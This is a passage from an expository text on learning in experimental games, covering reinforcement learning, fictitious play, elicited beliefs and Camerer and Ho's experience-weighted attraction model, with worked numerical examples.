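Students did not often seek information, although the first row seems to show that people experiment far too much. Sometimes two boxes had the same expected payoff but one had been tried less often, so choosing that one would have provided more information without lowering the expected payoff. In the two-box problems, students picked the less familiar box less than 20 per cent of the time when it was not the one they had just chosen.

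Much of what the table counts as experimenting was students staying with the same box. A student who stays with a box after several failures may be choosing the worse bet without trying to learn anything. Students switched after only 21 to 37 per cent of failures. They also switched after 6 to 10 per cent of successes, although the best possible strategy never switches after a success. Both rates fell as a problem went on, so students reacted to more than the latest result.

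Hudja and Woods first fitted 14 established strategies to each student. The most successful were reinforcement learning and a rule in which the chance of switching depends only on whether the last choice succeeded. They then modified reinforcement learning and a rule based on expected payoffs by adding a preference for the previous box. The logit formula subtracts a penalty from the value of every other box. Suppose a student values the previous box at 20 cents and the only other box at 25 cents, and λ is 0.1 when values are measured in cents. A penalty of 10 cents raises the probability of staying from 0.38 to 0.62.

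One of these two biased rules fitted 164 of the 215 students best, even when Hudja and Woods added adapted versions of experience-weighted attraction and of a model in which people rely on small samples of past results. Experience-weighted attraction fitted six students best and the sampling model one. The task put both models at a disadvantage, because they normally also use the payoffs from options not chosen, and students saw only the result from the box they chose. Because Hudja and Woods had designed the biased rules after seeing the data, they ran a new treatment in 2024 with shorter problems and 59 new participants. The biased rules fitted 43 of them best.

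The accidental experimenting was useful. In Hudja and Woods's simulations of the students' estimated strategies, reducing only the randomness, or only the tendency to stay on an inferior box, lowered average earnings. Some randomness seems to help people who do not plan their experiments.

Reinforcement helps less when success requires leaving an action that is currently paying. Hanaki, Kirman and Pezanis-Christou (2016) studied such tasks in *Counter Intuitive Learning*. In the strength and propensity models, each payoff from an action makes leaving it less likely, and a bias towards the previous choice makes leaving even less likely.

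### When noisy choice is an advantage

In a bandit task, randomness helps only by producing information. In a game it can also change what the opponent does. Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, studied players who differ in their payoff sensitivity, β. From time to time a player compares the current payoff with what the other action would have earned, and switches with probability

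1/(1 + exp(−β × gain from switching))

This is the logit rule with β in place of λ. Since these players know their forgone payoffs, they do not need to experiment to learn them.

In the prisoner's dilemma that Couto and colleagues use as an example, the more sensitive player earns more, but this is not always true in the snowdrift game. In that game, each player does best by defecting while the other cooperates, but both do worst if both defect. In their example, a player earns 1.5 by defecting against a cooperator, 1 if both cooperate, 0.1 by cooperating against a defector, and 0 if both defect. The game has two equilibria without randomness, each with one player cooperating and the other defecting.

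Suppose one player has β = 2 and the other β = 16, and the less sensitive player is in the worse position, earning 0.1. Defecting would lower that player's payoff by only 0.1, so the player defects with probability 0.45 when given the chance. Both players then earn nothing. When the more sensitive player gets a chance to revise, that player switches to cooperation with probability 0.83, which gives the less sensitive player 1.5. The reverse change is much rarer. The less sensitive player would lose 0.5 by leaving the better position and does so with probability 0.27, while the more sensitive player leaves the worse position with probability only 0.17. The less sensitive player therefore spends more time in the better position and earns more on average.

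Couto and colleagues then let sensitivity evolve by giving higher earners more offspring. In the prisoner's dilemma, sensitivity often rose without limit. In the snowdrift example, it rose at first, because very noisy players often fail to reach either equilibrium, but stopped well below 6. In some stag-hunt games, where players do well by coordinating, the population split into groups with different sensitivities.

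Thinking harder has no penalty in the model, so noise helps a player only through its effect on the opponent. That advantage may be one reason for low estimates of payoff sensitivity in games, besides carelessness or limited attention. But the result comes from simulated players and depends on the game and the learning rule. It also cannot explain the randomness of Hudja and Woods's students, who had no opponent to influence.

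## Belief learning and forgone payoffs

Belief learners use past play to estimate how likely each of an opponent's actions is, work out the expected payoff of each of their own actions, and favour the best one. Arthur's agents and Roth and Erev's simulated players are reinforcement learners and form no beliefs about what an opponent will do. In 1991 the game theorist Reinhard Selten called the two kinds of learning very different. Success and failure change a reinforcement learner's choice probabilities directly, whereas experience affects a belief learner's behaviour only by changing beliefs. Under the most common model of beliefs, however, the two differ mainly in how they treat forgone payoffs, which are the payoffs a player would have received from the actions not chosen.

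### Fictitious play and its variants

Duffy traces fictitious play to George Brown, who proposed it in 1951 as a way to calculate the value of a game. Julia Robinson proved that it converges to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, and Lloyd Shapley found a non-zero-sum game in which it does not. Economists later adopted it as a model of learning in which players treat the frequencies of the opponent's past choices as fixed probabilities, without considering that the opponent may be learning too.

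Old observations can mislead when the opponent's behaviour is changing, so weighted fictitious play can give them less weight. The latest round has a weight of 1, the round before it φ, the one before that φ², and so on, where the retention rate φ lies between 0 and 1. Setting φ to 1 gives ordinary fictitious play, while setting it to 0 makes the player respond only to the last round. The latter is called Cournot learning, after Augustin Cournot's 1838 model of competing firms.

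If the opponent chose A in the first six rounds and B in the last four, the player believes A will come next with probability 0.6 under fictitious play, 0.06 with φ = 0.5, and 0 under Cournot learning.

If players always choose the best response, a tiny change in belief can switch them from never choosing an action to always choosing it. Most applications avoid this by using the logit rule, and the model is then called stochastic fictitious play. Boylan and El-Gamal instead assumed that players usually make the best response but sometimes choose at random. According to Duffy, they found that across nine experiments, Cournot learning did better in some games but fictitious play did better overall.

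### How the belief drops out

Camerer and Ho built their model on a piece of algebra that turns weighted fictitious play into a rule about payoffs. Let N(t) be the weighted number of rounds a player has observed. Every round, the old number shrinks by the factor φ and the new round adds 1:

N(t) = φN(t − 1) + 1

Let b_k(t) be the player's belief, after round t, that the opponent will choose action k next. Let I_k(t) be 1 if the opponent chose k in round t and 0 otherwise. The new belief is a weighted average of the old belief and the latest observation:

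b_k(t) = [φN(t − 1) × b_k(t − 1) + I_k(t)]/N(t)

Now take one of the player's own actions, j, which pays π(j, k) when the opponent chooses k. Its expected payoff, E_j(t), is the sum of π(j, k) × b_k(t) over all the opponent's actions. We can therefore multiply both sides of the belief formula by π(j, k) and add up over k. The left side becomes E_j(t), and the old beliefs on the right become the old expected payoff. In the last term, I_k(t) is zero for every action except the one the opponent actually chose, so only the payoff of j against that action remains. If we call this payoff π_j(t), the result is

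E_j(t) = [φN(t − 1) × E_j(t − 1) + π_j(t)]/N(t)

No belief appears in this formula. π_j(t) is the payoff the player earned in round t if they chose j, and the forgone payoff if they did not. The expected payoff of each action is therefore a weighted average of what the action earned or would have earned in every past round. An initial belief enters the average as if it were earlier experience.

We can check this in a game from Nyarko and Schotter (2002), in *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*. Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell:

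| | Player 2 picks Green | Player 2 picks Red |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 picks Green | 6, 2 | 3, 5 |
| Player 1 picks Red | 3, 5 | 5, 3 |

Suppose that φ = 0.5, that Player 1 has no initial belief, and that the first three rounds go as follows:

| Round | Player 1 picks | Player 2 picks | Green pays | Red pays | Belief that Player 2 will pick Green | Weighted average for Green | Weighted average for Red |
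|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | Green | 6 (forgone) | 3 | 1.00 | 6.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | Green | Red | 3 | 5 (forgone) | 0.33 | 4.00 | 4.33 |
| 3 | Red | Green | 6 (forgone) | 3 | 0.71 | 5.14 | 3.57 |

After round 3, N is 1.75. Green's average is (0.5 × 1.5 × 4 + 6)/1.75, or 5.14. Its expected payoff under the belief is the same, 0.714 × 6 + 0.286 × 3. For Red, both methods give 3.57.

Player 1 has earned 3 in every round, the lowest payoff in the table. Someone who averaged only earned payoffs would now rate the two actions equally, and a player in the Roth–Erev model, which subtracts the lowest payoff, would have learned nothing. The belief learner clearly prefers Green because it would have paid 6 in two of the three rounds.

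### Where the equivalence ends

Weighted fictitious play gives forgone payoffs the same weight as earned ones, and reinforcement learning gives them no weight. Camerer and Ho made this weight an adjustable parameter, δ. Roth and Erev's model also adds payoffs up instead of averaging them, but reinforcement learning doesn't require this.

Unlike a reinforcement learner, a weighted fictitious player normally has to know the payoff table and see the opponent's choices. But the algebra implies that someone who was told after every round what each action would have paid could make the same choices without knowing the table, seeing the opponent's choices or even realising there was an opponent. Choices alone therefore can't show whether such a person has beliefs.

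The equivalence holds only if beliefs are weighted frequencies of past actions. In the example, Player 2 has picked Green, Red and Green. A player who notices the alternation will expect Red next and choose Red, although Green has the higher average payoff. Someone who thinks about the opponent's incentives, or who acts on a hunch, can also choose an action with a lower average.

Starting values can also break the equivalence. In this game, the values of Green and Red depend on the same probability, so any belief that makes Green worth 6 must make Red worth 3. A player who simply averages payoffs could start by valuing Green at 6 and Red at 5, a pair of values that no belief could produce.

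### Evidence from people's choices

Cheung and Friedman, in *Individual Learning in Normal Form Games*, estimated a belief-learning model for individual players. Some players had long memories and behaved much as fictitious play predicts, some responded mainly to the latest round, and others were in between. A version that treated all players as identical fitted significantly worse and sometimes led to wrong conclusions. Duffy reports that the typical retention rate was significantly above 0 and below 1. These estimates describe how quickly people forget, but they do not test whether people use forgone payoffs, because the model gives those payoffs full weight by assumption.

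Experiments that vary what people can see provide a more direct test. Duffy concludes from work by Blume and colleagues that reinforcement models do slightly better when people see only their own results, and that people who can see their opponents' past choices seem to use them. This would be expected if people consider forgone payoffs whenever they can work them out.

Belief learning has also predicted where groups end up. In an experiment by Van Huyck and colleagues, people's payoffs depended on the median choice in their group, and the game had two equilibria in which everyone made the same choice. Both Cournot learning and fictitious play predict that the starting median determines which equilibrium a group reaches, and Duffy calls the predictions remarkably accurate. By the algebra above, though, people who averaged earned and forgone payoffs would have behaved the same way without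 forming any beliefs.

Direct comparisons of the two kinds of model have been less conclusive. Nick Feltovich tested both in 2000 using games in which players had different information. Duffy cites this work as evidence that the models' predictions are often too similar to tell apart and that which model does better depends on details of the game and the data. The similarity is unsurprising because an action that would have paid well in most rounds usually also pays well when chosen, so both kinds of learner become more likely to choose it.

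### Asking people what they believe

Nyarko and Schotter asked players for their beliefs instead of inferring them from choices. In their main experiment, 28 students at New York University played the Green and Red game for 60 rounds, each against one fixed opponent. Before every choice, they wrote down how likely they thought the opponent was to pick each colour.

The students earned money for accurate predictions. If r was the probability a student had given to the colour the opponent then chose, the student received 10 − 10(1 − r)² cents. Under this rule, students who care only about their average earnings do best by reporting what they believe. A student who thinks Red has a 70 per cent chance earns 7.9 cents on average by writing 0.7, but 7.5 by writing 0.5 and 7.0 by writing 1. Students could earn at most $6 from predictions, compared with an average of about $15 from the game. The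 prediction payments were kept small so that nobody would be tempted to play badly in order to be predictable.

The stated beliefs differed from fictitious-play beliefs, which are based on past frequencies, by about 0.25 on average, and the gap did not shrink with experience. Stated beliefs moved by an average of 0.28 from one round to the next, whereas by round 30 one more observation can change a fictitious-play belief by at most about 0.03.

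About 75 per cent of people's choices were best responses to the beliefs they had written down, and about 55 per cent were best responses to fictitious-play or Cournot beliefs. Choosing at random would give 50 per cent.

The table shows how well several models fitted individual choices, with parameters estimated separately for each student. Lower scores are better, and a model that always predicted 50:50 would score 0.25. The last column comes from *Comparing Learning Models With Ideal Micro Experimental Data Sets*, which also scored the models on whether their predictions rose and fell when people switched colours.

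| Model | Choices, fixed opponent | Choices, random opponents | Changes in choices, fixed opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated beliefs | 0.126 | 0.121 | 0.255 |
| Experience-weighted attraction | 0.198 | 0.171 | 0.477 |
| Weighted fictitious play | 0.206 | 0.182 | 0.436 |
| Fictitious play | 0.228 | 0.198 | 0.512 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.247 | 0.235 | 0.527 |

The model with stated beliefs easily outperforms the others, but only it uses what each student wrote down just before choosing. *Comparing Learning Models* argues that earlier comparisons were unfair to belief learning, because researchers can observe everything that goes into a reinforcement model but usually have to substitute past frequencies for beliefs. This is a good reason not to reject belief learning just because fictitious play fits badly, but it doesn't help forecast the choices of people who haven't been asked about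 their beliefs.

Among the models that use only past play, weighted fictitious play fitted better than reinforcement learning for 25 of the 28 students with fixed opponents. This suggests that forgone payoffs matter, but the reinforcement model also lacked forgetting and used the proportional rule, which may explain part of the gap.

The stated beliefs also cast doubt on what estimated retention rates mean. When Nyarko and Schotter estimated φ from each student's choices, the values averaged about zero and many were negative, which would mean that the influence of past rounds alternates in sign. When they chose the φ that best matched each student's stated beliefs, the values clustered around 1. With φ near 1, the model's belief barely changes from round to round. The stated beliefs swung up and down, and a nearly constant belief in the middle of that range was the closest fit that weighted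 frequencies could provide. The high values therefore do not mean that the students remembered every round equally well.

### Why stated beliefs swing

One possible explanation is that students were trying to outguess a particular opponent. Nyarko and Schotter tested this by giving 28 other students a new, randomly chosen opponent every round. Beliefs still moved by an average of 0.22 per round, and the difference from the first group was not statistically significant.

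The students may simply have followed hunches that they thought would beat a plain average, but their predictions earned an average of $4.26 with fixed opponents, while fictitious-play beliefs would have earned $4.43. The payment formula implies that writing 50:50 every time would have earned $4.50. Stated beliefs did beat fictitious play when Nyarko and Schotter removed the squares from the formula, but that version rewards extreme predictions even when the forecaster is unsure. The opponents were evidently hard to predict, as one would expect in a game whose only equilibrium is in mixed strategies.

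The students may also have decided what to play first and then written down a belief that justified it. Their stated beliefs would then match their own choices well and predict their opponents badly, which is roughly what happened. Nyarko and Schotter reply that the students cannot have been justifying choices based on fictitious play, since many choices were best responses to stated beliefs but not to fictitious-play beliefs. That rules out only one way of making the original decision, and a student who chose Red on impulse could still have found a belief to support it.

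### Whether asking changes play

Asking people for their beliefs may make them think more about their opponents. Nyarko and Schotter repeated their experiment with 26 students without asking them for their beliefs, and concluded that behaviour was much the same. Best responses to fictitious-play beliefs were more common in this group, at 59 per cent compared with 55 per cent.

Rutström and Wilcox (2008), in *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs*, designed an experiment that was more likely to detect an effect. They used Ochs's matching pennies. Player 1 won 19 units, or $3.80, if both players picked A, and every other win paid 20 cents. Pairs played 36 rounds together. One group received no questions about beliefs, a second guessed the opponent's next choice without reward, and a third stated probabilities and earned money for accuracy, much as in New York.

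Paying for stated probabilities significantly changed how Player 1 behaved. Simple guesses had no significant effect compared with not asking, and neither method changed Player 2's behaviour. To see what had changed, Rutström and Wilcox estimated Player 1's initial beliefs from the choices in each group:

| | Player 1's estimated initial belief that Player 2 would pick A | Share of Player 2s who picked A in round 1 |
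|---|---|---|
| No question about beliefs | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| Unpaid guess | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| Paid probability | 0.45 | 0.35 |

The first estimate is imprecise, but the players who had to state probabilities seem to have started with a much more realistic view. The others needed perhaps 20 rounds to catch up. Belief-learning models also fitted Player 1's choices better in the group that stated probabilities, so asking for probabilities may have produced some of the belief learning it was meant to measure.

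In this game, Rutström and Wilcox predicted choices better from beliefs they inferred from past play than from the beliefs players stated. Their formula for inferring beliefs combined overall weighted frequencies with what the opponent had done after similar rounds. They suggest that people may not have direct access to the beliefs behind their choices. Someone who feels drawn to option A may have to work out what they must believe, and can get it wrong.

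Rutström and Wilcox offer two explanations for the different results in New York. The first is that their game was better suited to detecting a change. The second is that its large prize may attract Player 1 to A automatically, until being asked about the opponent makes the player think more carefully. Neither player in the Green and Red game has such a tempting option, and neither does Player 2 in matching pennies. The second explanation is a conjecture based on a few games. If it is correct, the close match between stated beliefs and choices that Nyarko and Schotter found may not hold in games where one payoff stands out.

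## The experience-weighted attraction model

Camerer and Ho's model has an adjustable weight on forgone payoffs. It also covers two other differences between learning rules: how quickly they discount past payoffs, and whether they add payoffs up or average them.

### The equations

The model keeps an experience weight, N(t), which measures how much past experience a player has, with the latest round counting as 1. It also keeps an attraction, A_j(t), for each action j. After each round, the experience weight changes according to

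N(t) = (1 − κ)φN(t − 1) + 1

and each attraction according to

A_j(t) = [φN(t − 1) × A_j(t − 1) + w_j(t) × π_j(t)]/N(t)

Here π_j(t) is what action j paid, or would have paid, against the opponent's actual choice. The weight w_j(t) is 1 for the action the player chose and δ for every other action. The logit rule then gives the chance of each action in the next round:

P_j(t + 1) = exp(λA_j(t))/[sum of exp(λA_k(t)) over all actions k]

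The numerator of the attraction formula is a running total of weighted payoffs, in which each old payoff loses a fraction 1 − φ of its weight every round. The cumulation parameter κ affects only the divisor, N(t). The attraction equals the total when κ = 1, because N(t) is then 1 from the end of the first round on. When κ = 0, N(t) is a count of past rounds, discounted at the same rate as the payoffs, so the attraction is a weighted average.

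Camerer and Ho's 1999 paper uses a separate discount rate for experience, ρ, instead of κ, so that N(t) = ρN(t − 1) + 1. The two versions are equivalent if ρ = (1 − κ)φ, or κ = 1 − ρ/φ when φ is above zero. κ is easier to interpret because the meaning of ρ depends on φ. For example, when ρ = 0.45, attractions are averages if φ is also 0.45, but halfway between averages and totals (κ = 0.5) if φ is 0.9.

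### One round by hand

Suppose N(0) = 1, both attractions start at 0, and φ = 0.9. A player picks A and earns 4, while B would have earned 10. With κ = 0, N(1) is 0.9 + 1 = 1.9. If δ = 0.5, A's attraction becomes 4/1.9 = 2.11 and B's becomes 0.5 × 10/1.9 = 2.63. With κ = 1, the attractions are 4 and 5. The table gives the chance of picking A again when λ = 1.

| δ | Attractions of A and B, κ = 0 | Chance of repeating A | Attractions of A and B, κ = 1 | Chance of repeating A |
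|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.11 and 0 | 0.89 | 4 and 0 | 0.98 |
| 0.4 | 2.11 and 2.11 | 0.50 | 4 and 4 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 2.11 and 2.63 | 0.37 | 4 and 5 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 2.11 and 5.26 | 0.04 | 4 and 10 | 0.002 |

In the model, the player is more likely to repeat A than switch to B when δ is below 0.4, and more likely to switch when δ is above 0.4. This threshold is the ratio of the earned payoff to the forgone one, 4/10, and κ cannot change it because the model divides both attractions by the same number.

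This dividing value depends on where zero falls on the payoff scale. If an experimenter adds 10 to both payoffs, they become 14 and 20, and the model favours repeating A for any δ below 0.7. Camerer, Ho and Chong, in *Behavioural Game Theory*, subtract the lowest payoff in the game from every payoff to avoid negative numbers. If the lowest payoff here were 4, the two payoffs would become 0 and 6, and any δ above zero would favour switching. The choice of zero matters unless δ = 1, when adding a constant to every payoff raises every attraction by the same amount. Comparing values of δ across studies therefore requires checking how the researchers scaled the payoffs. The colour-guessing experiments described earlier also count against using the lowest payoff as a general zero point.

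### What the parameters mean

Camerer and colleagues link the forgone-payoff weight δ to imagination, regret and attention to opportunity costs. It may also depend on how reliable a player's information about forgone payoffs is. They suggest, "very roughly", that learning involves two mental processes: a fast, automatic one that reinforces whatever the player did, and a slower, deliberate one that evaluates whether another action would have done better. On this view δ measures the strength of the deliberate process. Time pressure may prevent that process from starting, so a testable prediction is that time pressure should lower δ. However, an intermediate δ is not by itself evidence of two processes, because the equations describe only how much each payoff counts.

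A higher δ matters most for actions that people rarely try. If the best action starts with a probability of 0.05, a reinforcement learner needs 20 rounds on average to learn anything about it, even if that probability does not fall. A player with δ = 0.5 learns about it in every round, but gives its payoff half as much weight when it is not chosen.

The retention rate φ can describe forgetting, but Camerer and colleagues find it more interesting as a deliberate choice to discard old information when the environment is changing. A payoff loses half its weight in about seven rounds when φ = 0.9, and in one round when φ = 0.5. A low φ lets a player respond quickly when an opponent changes strategy, but it also makes the player's choices change erratically when the opponent's behaviour is just random.

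The initial experience weight N(0) measures how firmly a player holds their starting attractions, in rounds of experience. Suppose both attractions in the worked round had started at 5, with κ = 0 and δ = 0.5. B would end the round ahead by 0.53 with N(0) = 1, but by only 0.10 with N(0) = 10. Camerer and colleagues found that N(0) made little difference to how well the model fitted, and set it to 1 in their later work.

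When κ = 0, the experience weight N(t) also slows learning as it grows, because the newest payoff has a weight of 1/N(t). If φ = 1, N(t) grows by 1 every round and learning keeps slowing. If φ = 0.9, N(t) levels off at 10 and the weight on each new payoff settles at one tenth. Roth and Erev's basic model and their version with forgetting differ in a similar way.

### Why adding payoffs up sharpens choices

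*Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2011) describes κ as moving the model between average and cumulative reinforcement. Camerer and colleagues originally included it because some existing learning rules used averages and others used totals. They also interpreted it as a rough measure of how readily people stop exploring and settle on a good action.

Suppose one action would earn 1 more than the other in every round, δ = 1, φ = 0.9, λ = 1, N(0) = 1, and the attractions start equal. The chance of choosing the better action then develops as follows:

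| Rounds completed | κ = 0 | κ = 0.5 | κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.999 |
| Long-run limit | 0.73 | 0.996 | 0.99995 |

The gap between two averages cannot exceed the gap between the payoffs, which is 1, while the gap between two totals grows to 1/(1 − φ), or 10. Since the logit rule multiplies the gap by λ, the same λ implies much sharper choices with totals than with averages. Values of λ from models with different values of κ are therefore on different scales and not directly comparable.

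A change in λ can even cancel a change in κ. In this example, a player with κ = 1 and λ = 0.1 has the same choice probabilities in every round as one with κ = 0, λ = 1 and N(0) = 10. More generally, when φ is below 1, N(t) eventually settles at 1/[1 − (1 − κ)φ], and from then on κ just rescales the attractions. κ and λ can therefore be distinguished only in the rounds before N(t) settles, and even then N(0) can make it hard to tell them apart. Unless λ is also known, a high κ is weak evidence that someone has stopped exploring. The distinction is clearer if φ = 1, because the gap between totals grows without limit and the gap between averages does not.

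### A moving aspiration level

Erev and Roth added a reference point to their model so that a poor payoff could make an action less likely. The EWA model produces a similar effect without a reference point. Its logit probabilities depend on differences between attractions, so an action becomes more likely only if its attraction rises relative to those of the alternatives.

Take two actions and let D be the chosen action's lead over the other before the round (a negative number if it was behind). With κ = 0, the update formula implies that the chosen action becomes more likely only if

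earned payoff > δ × forgone payoff + D

The right-hand side works like an aspiration level, the payoff a player needs to be satisfied. It rises when the other action would have given a high payoff and when the chosen action already has a large lead. With κ = 1 and N(0) = 1, the last term is (1 − φ)D, so a large lead raises the aspiration level much less.

After the worked round with κ = 0 and δ = 0.5, B's attraction exceeds A's by 0.53. If the player then picks B and A would have earned 4, B becomes more likely to be chosen again only if it pays more than 0.5 × 4 + 0.53 = 2.53. If A would have earned 10, the threshold is 5.53. A payoff of 4 from B therefore makes B more likely in the first case and less likely in the second.

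### The cube

Camerer and colleagues picture the model as a cube whose three axes are δ, φ and κ, each running from 0 to 1. Every point in the cube is a different learning rule. Several familiar rules lie on its edges and corners, and each also puts a condition on N(0):

| Rule | δ | φ | κ | N(0) | New attraction of each action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative reinforcement | 0 | 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | φ × old attraction + earned payoff |
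| Averaged reinforcement | 0 | Below 1 | 0 | 1/(1 − φ) | φ × old attraction + (1 − φ) × earned payoff |
| Weighted fictitious play | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | Weight of the initial belief | Weighted average of earned and forgone payoffs |
| Fictitious play | 1 | 1 | 0 | Weight of the initial belief | Plain average of earned and forgone payoffs |
| Cournot learning | 1 | 0 | 0 | Any | Latest earned or forgone payoff |

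In the two reinforcement rows, the earned payoff is zero for an action the player did not choose.

Substituting the values into the equations gives each row. For cumulative reinforcement, κ = 1 removes past experience from N(t), so N(t) = 1, and δ = 0 removes the forgone payoffs. Starting with N(0) = 1 means that N(0) does not rescale the initial attractions in the total. The result is Roth and Erev's rule with forgetting but no experimentation, if φ = 1 − f and the proportional rule replaces the logit rule.

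For averaged reinforcement, N(0) = 1/(1 − φ), so N(1) = φ/(1 − φ) + 1, which is again 1/(1 − φ). N(t) therefore never changes, and each new payoff gets a weight of 1 − φ. The name is slightly misleading, because the average includes a zero for every round in which the player did not choose the action. If an action always pays 4 but the player picks it only every other round, its attraction hovers around 2. Sarin and Vahid's players would value it at 4, because they do not update their assessment of an action they did not choose. Averaged reinforcement thus gives higher attractions to actions that a player chooses often, even when they pay no more each time.

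The belief-learning rows depend on the identity derived earlier between expected payoffs and weighted averages, so their initial attractions must be the expected payoffs under some belief. Under fictitious play, N(t) = N(0) + t, so an initial belief with N(0) = 5 counts as much as five rounds of observation. Under Cournot learning, φ = 0 removes the influence of everything before the latest round, including N(0), and κ has no effect.

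Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, point out that strict best responses also require an infinite λ. With a finite λ, the same settings of δ, φ and κ give the stochastic versions of these rules. Pangallo and colleagues also derive the replicator equation by setting δ = 1, φ = 1 and κ above zero and letting λ shrink towards zero. Börgers and Sarin had derived the same kind of path from a rule that ignores forgone payoffs, so observing replicator dynamics in a group's behaviour would not show whether its members use forgone payoffs.

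### When forgone payoffs are unknown

The basic model requires players to know what every other action would have earned, which they cannot know in a bandit task or in many bargaining games. Suppose a proposer with 10 units to divide demands 5 and the responder accepts. A demand of 4 would presumably have been accepted too, but the proposer cannot tell whether a demand of 8 would have earned 8 or nothing.

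A modeller can leave out the payoffs a player cannot know. Camerer and colleagues suggest replacing them with the average of the possible payoffs or with a rule based on past results. If a proposer's demand of 5 is accepted, 5 is added to the running total for that demand. A demand of 8 would have earned either 8 or 0, so with δ = 0.5, using the average adds 2 to its total. If the proposer instead assumes that the demand of 8 would have earned what it earned last time, its total rises by either 4 or 0.

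Anderson and Camerer (2000), in *Experience-weighted attraction learning in sender-receiver signaling games*, studied games in which a sender knows their own type, such as strong or weak, and the receiver sees only the message the sender chooses. After the receiver responds, the sender can work out what the other type would have earned from the same message, but not how the receiver would have responded to a different message. They therefore first updated the attraction of the chosen message for both types and left that of the unchosen message alone. This version predicted the speed of switching better than an earlier rule by Brandts and Holt, which captured only the direction, and it also forecast better than reinforcement models. Anderson and Camerer improved the predictions further by updating the attraction of the unchosen message from the set of payoffs it might have earned.

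That improvement suggests that people draw some conclusions about actions whose results they have not seen. But the modeller also chooses a method for guessing those results, and this choice is not counted as a parameter. A researcher who tries several methods and keeps the best one has made the model more flexible than the equations suggest.

Camerer and colleagues also connect guesses about forgone payoffs to two other kinds of learning. Players who believe that payoffs rise steadily from their own choice to the best response tend to move toward it, especially if they reinforce nearby actions more than distant ones. Players who see someone similar succeed may infer that they would have earned more by doing the same, and imitate that person. Camerer and colleagues doubt that such inferences fully explain how people learn by observing others.

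### Extra parameters or a different account of learning?

EWA has five parameters (δ, φ, κ, λ and N(0)), not counting the initial attractions, while weighted fictitious play, as Camerer and colleagues estimate it, has two. Because EWA contains its rivals as special cases, a better fit to the data used to set its parameters does not show that it is a better model. Ho, Camerer and Chong, in *Self-tuning experience weighted attraction learning in games*, responded to the criticism that EWA has too many parameters by fixing some and replacing others with functions of experience.

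Camerer and colleagues defend the full model as a way to check whether a simpler one is too simple. They penalise the full model for its extra parameters or test it on new data, so it can do worse than the simpler one. They also argue that points inside the cube describe a kind of learning that neither parent model allows, in which forgone payoffs count, but less than earned ones.

Varying the forgone payoff in the worked round shows what this claim adds. The table gives the chance of repeating an action that earned 4, with κ = 1 and λ = 1.

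| | Other action would have earned 6 | Other action would have earned 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner (δ = 0) | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Player who counts all payoffs equally (δ = 1) | 0.12 | 0.002 |
| Group made up of equal numbers of the two | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Player with δ = 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

A player with δ = 0.5 sticks with a strategy after missing a slightly better payoff but usually switches after missing a much better one. Neither a reinforcement learner nor a player who counts all payoffs equally behaves this way, and neither does a group that mixes the two. Testing whether people behave this way requires data on individuals, because fitting one δ to a mixed group may give an intermediate value that describes nobody in it.

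Pangallo and colleagues show that intermediate values can also change the outcome of play. In one prisoner's dilemma, with κ = 1 and φ = 1, mutual cooperation is stable when δ is below two thirds and unstable when it is above. Each player compares the payoff from cooperating with δ times the payoff they would have earned by defecting, as in the worked round. Under fictitious play, mutual cooperation is never stable, because players give full weight to the payoff they would have earned by defecting. Pangallo and colleagues caution that people who meet the same opponent repeatedly may use strategies such as tit-for-tat, which this version of the model leaves out.

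In matching pennies with δ = 1, longer memory helps play settle at the mixed equilibrium when payoffs average out, because each new payoff then moves the attractions less. When payoffs add up, shorter memory helps, because forgetting keeps the attractions from growing far apart. With κ = 0.25, the effect of longer memory reverses at φ = 0.75. Pangallo and colleagues hold λ fixed in these comparisons, so the reversal comes from how φ and κ scale the attractions. They also assume that N(t) has settled and that players observe each other's choice probabilities instead of single choices. These results describe the equations, not necessarily how people behave.

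Predicting behaviour in a new game is a harder test of EWA than fitting past play, because the point in the cube, given by δ, φ and κ, must be chosen in advance. In Erev and colleagues' randomly generated games, EWA predicted new games less well than its fit had suggested. If the best values of δ, φ and κ change unpredictably from game to game, the model can describe how people learned in a game only after they have played it.

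## What the EWA estimates show in laboratory games

In the study that introduced the model, Camerer and Ho tested it on three kinds of game: constant-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss; a coordination game, in which people try to match the median choice of their group; and beauty contests, in which people try to guess a fraction of the group's average guess. They estimated the model's parameters from part of each data set and used them to predict the rest.

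The forgone-payoff weight δ was generally around 0.5, so a payoff people had missed counted about half as much as one they had earned. The retention rate φ was between about 0.8 and 1. After ten rounds, a payoff keeps 11 per cent of its weight if φ is 0.8 and all of it if φ is 1. The discount rate for experience, ρ, varied across games from 0, where attractions behave like running totals (κ = 1 − ρ/φ = 1), to φ, where they behave like averages (κ = 0).

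EWA generally did better than both reinforcement and belief learning, although belief models did better in some of the constant-sum games. In the working-paper version, Camerer and Ho report that reinforcement models often beat belief models on the data used for estimation but did worse on the remaining data. Some of the reinforcement models' advantage on the estimation data must therefore have come from patterns that did not recur in the rest.

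### Constant-sum games

The constant-sum data came from an experiment that Mookherjee and Sopher ran at the Delhi School of Economics in 1993 and reported in *Learning and Decision Costs in Experimental Constant Sum Games* (1997). In its four versions, players had either four or six actions, and a win paid either 5 or 10 rupees. Twenty master's students played each version for 40 rounds in fixed pairs. They earned about 150 rupees on average, a quarter of the monthly cost of room and board in a student dormitory.

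The table shows Player 1's chance of winning in the four-action game. Player 2 wins whenever Player 1 loses.

| | Player 2 picks 1 | Player 2 picks 2 | Player 2 picks 3 | Player 2 picks 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 picks 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Player 1 picks 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Player 1 picks 3 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Player 1 picks 4 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 |

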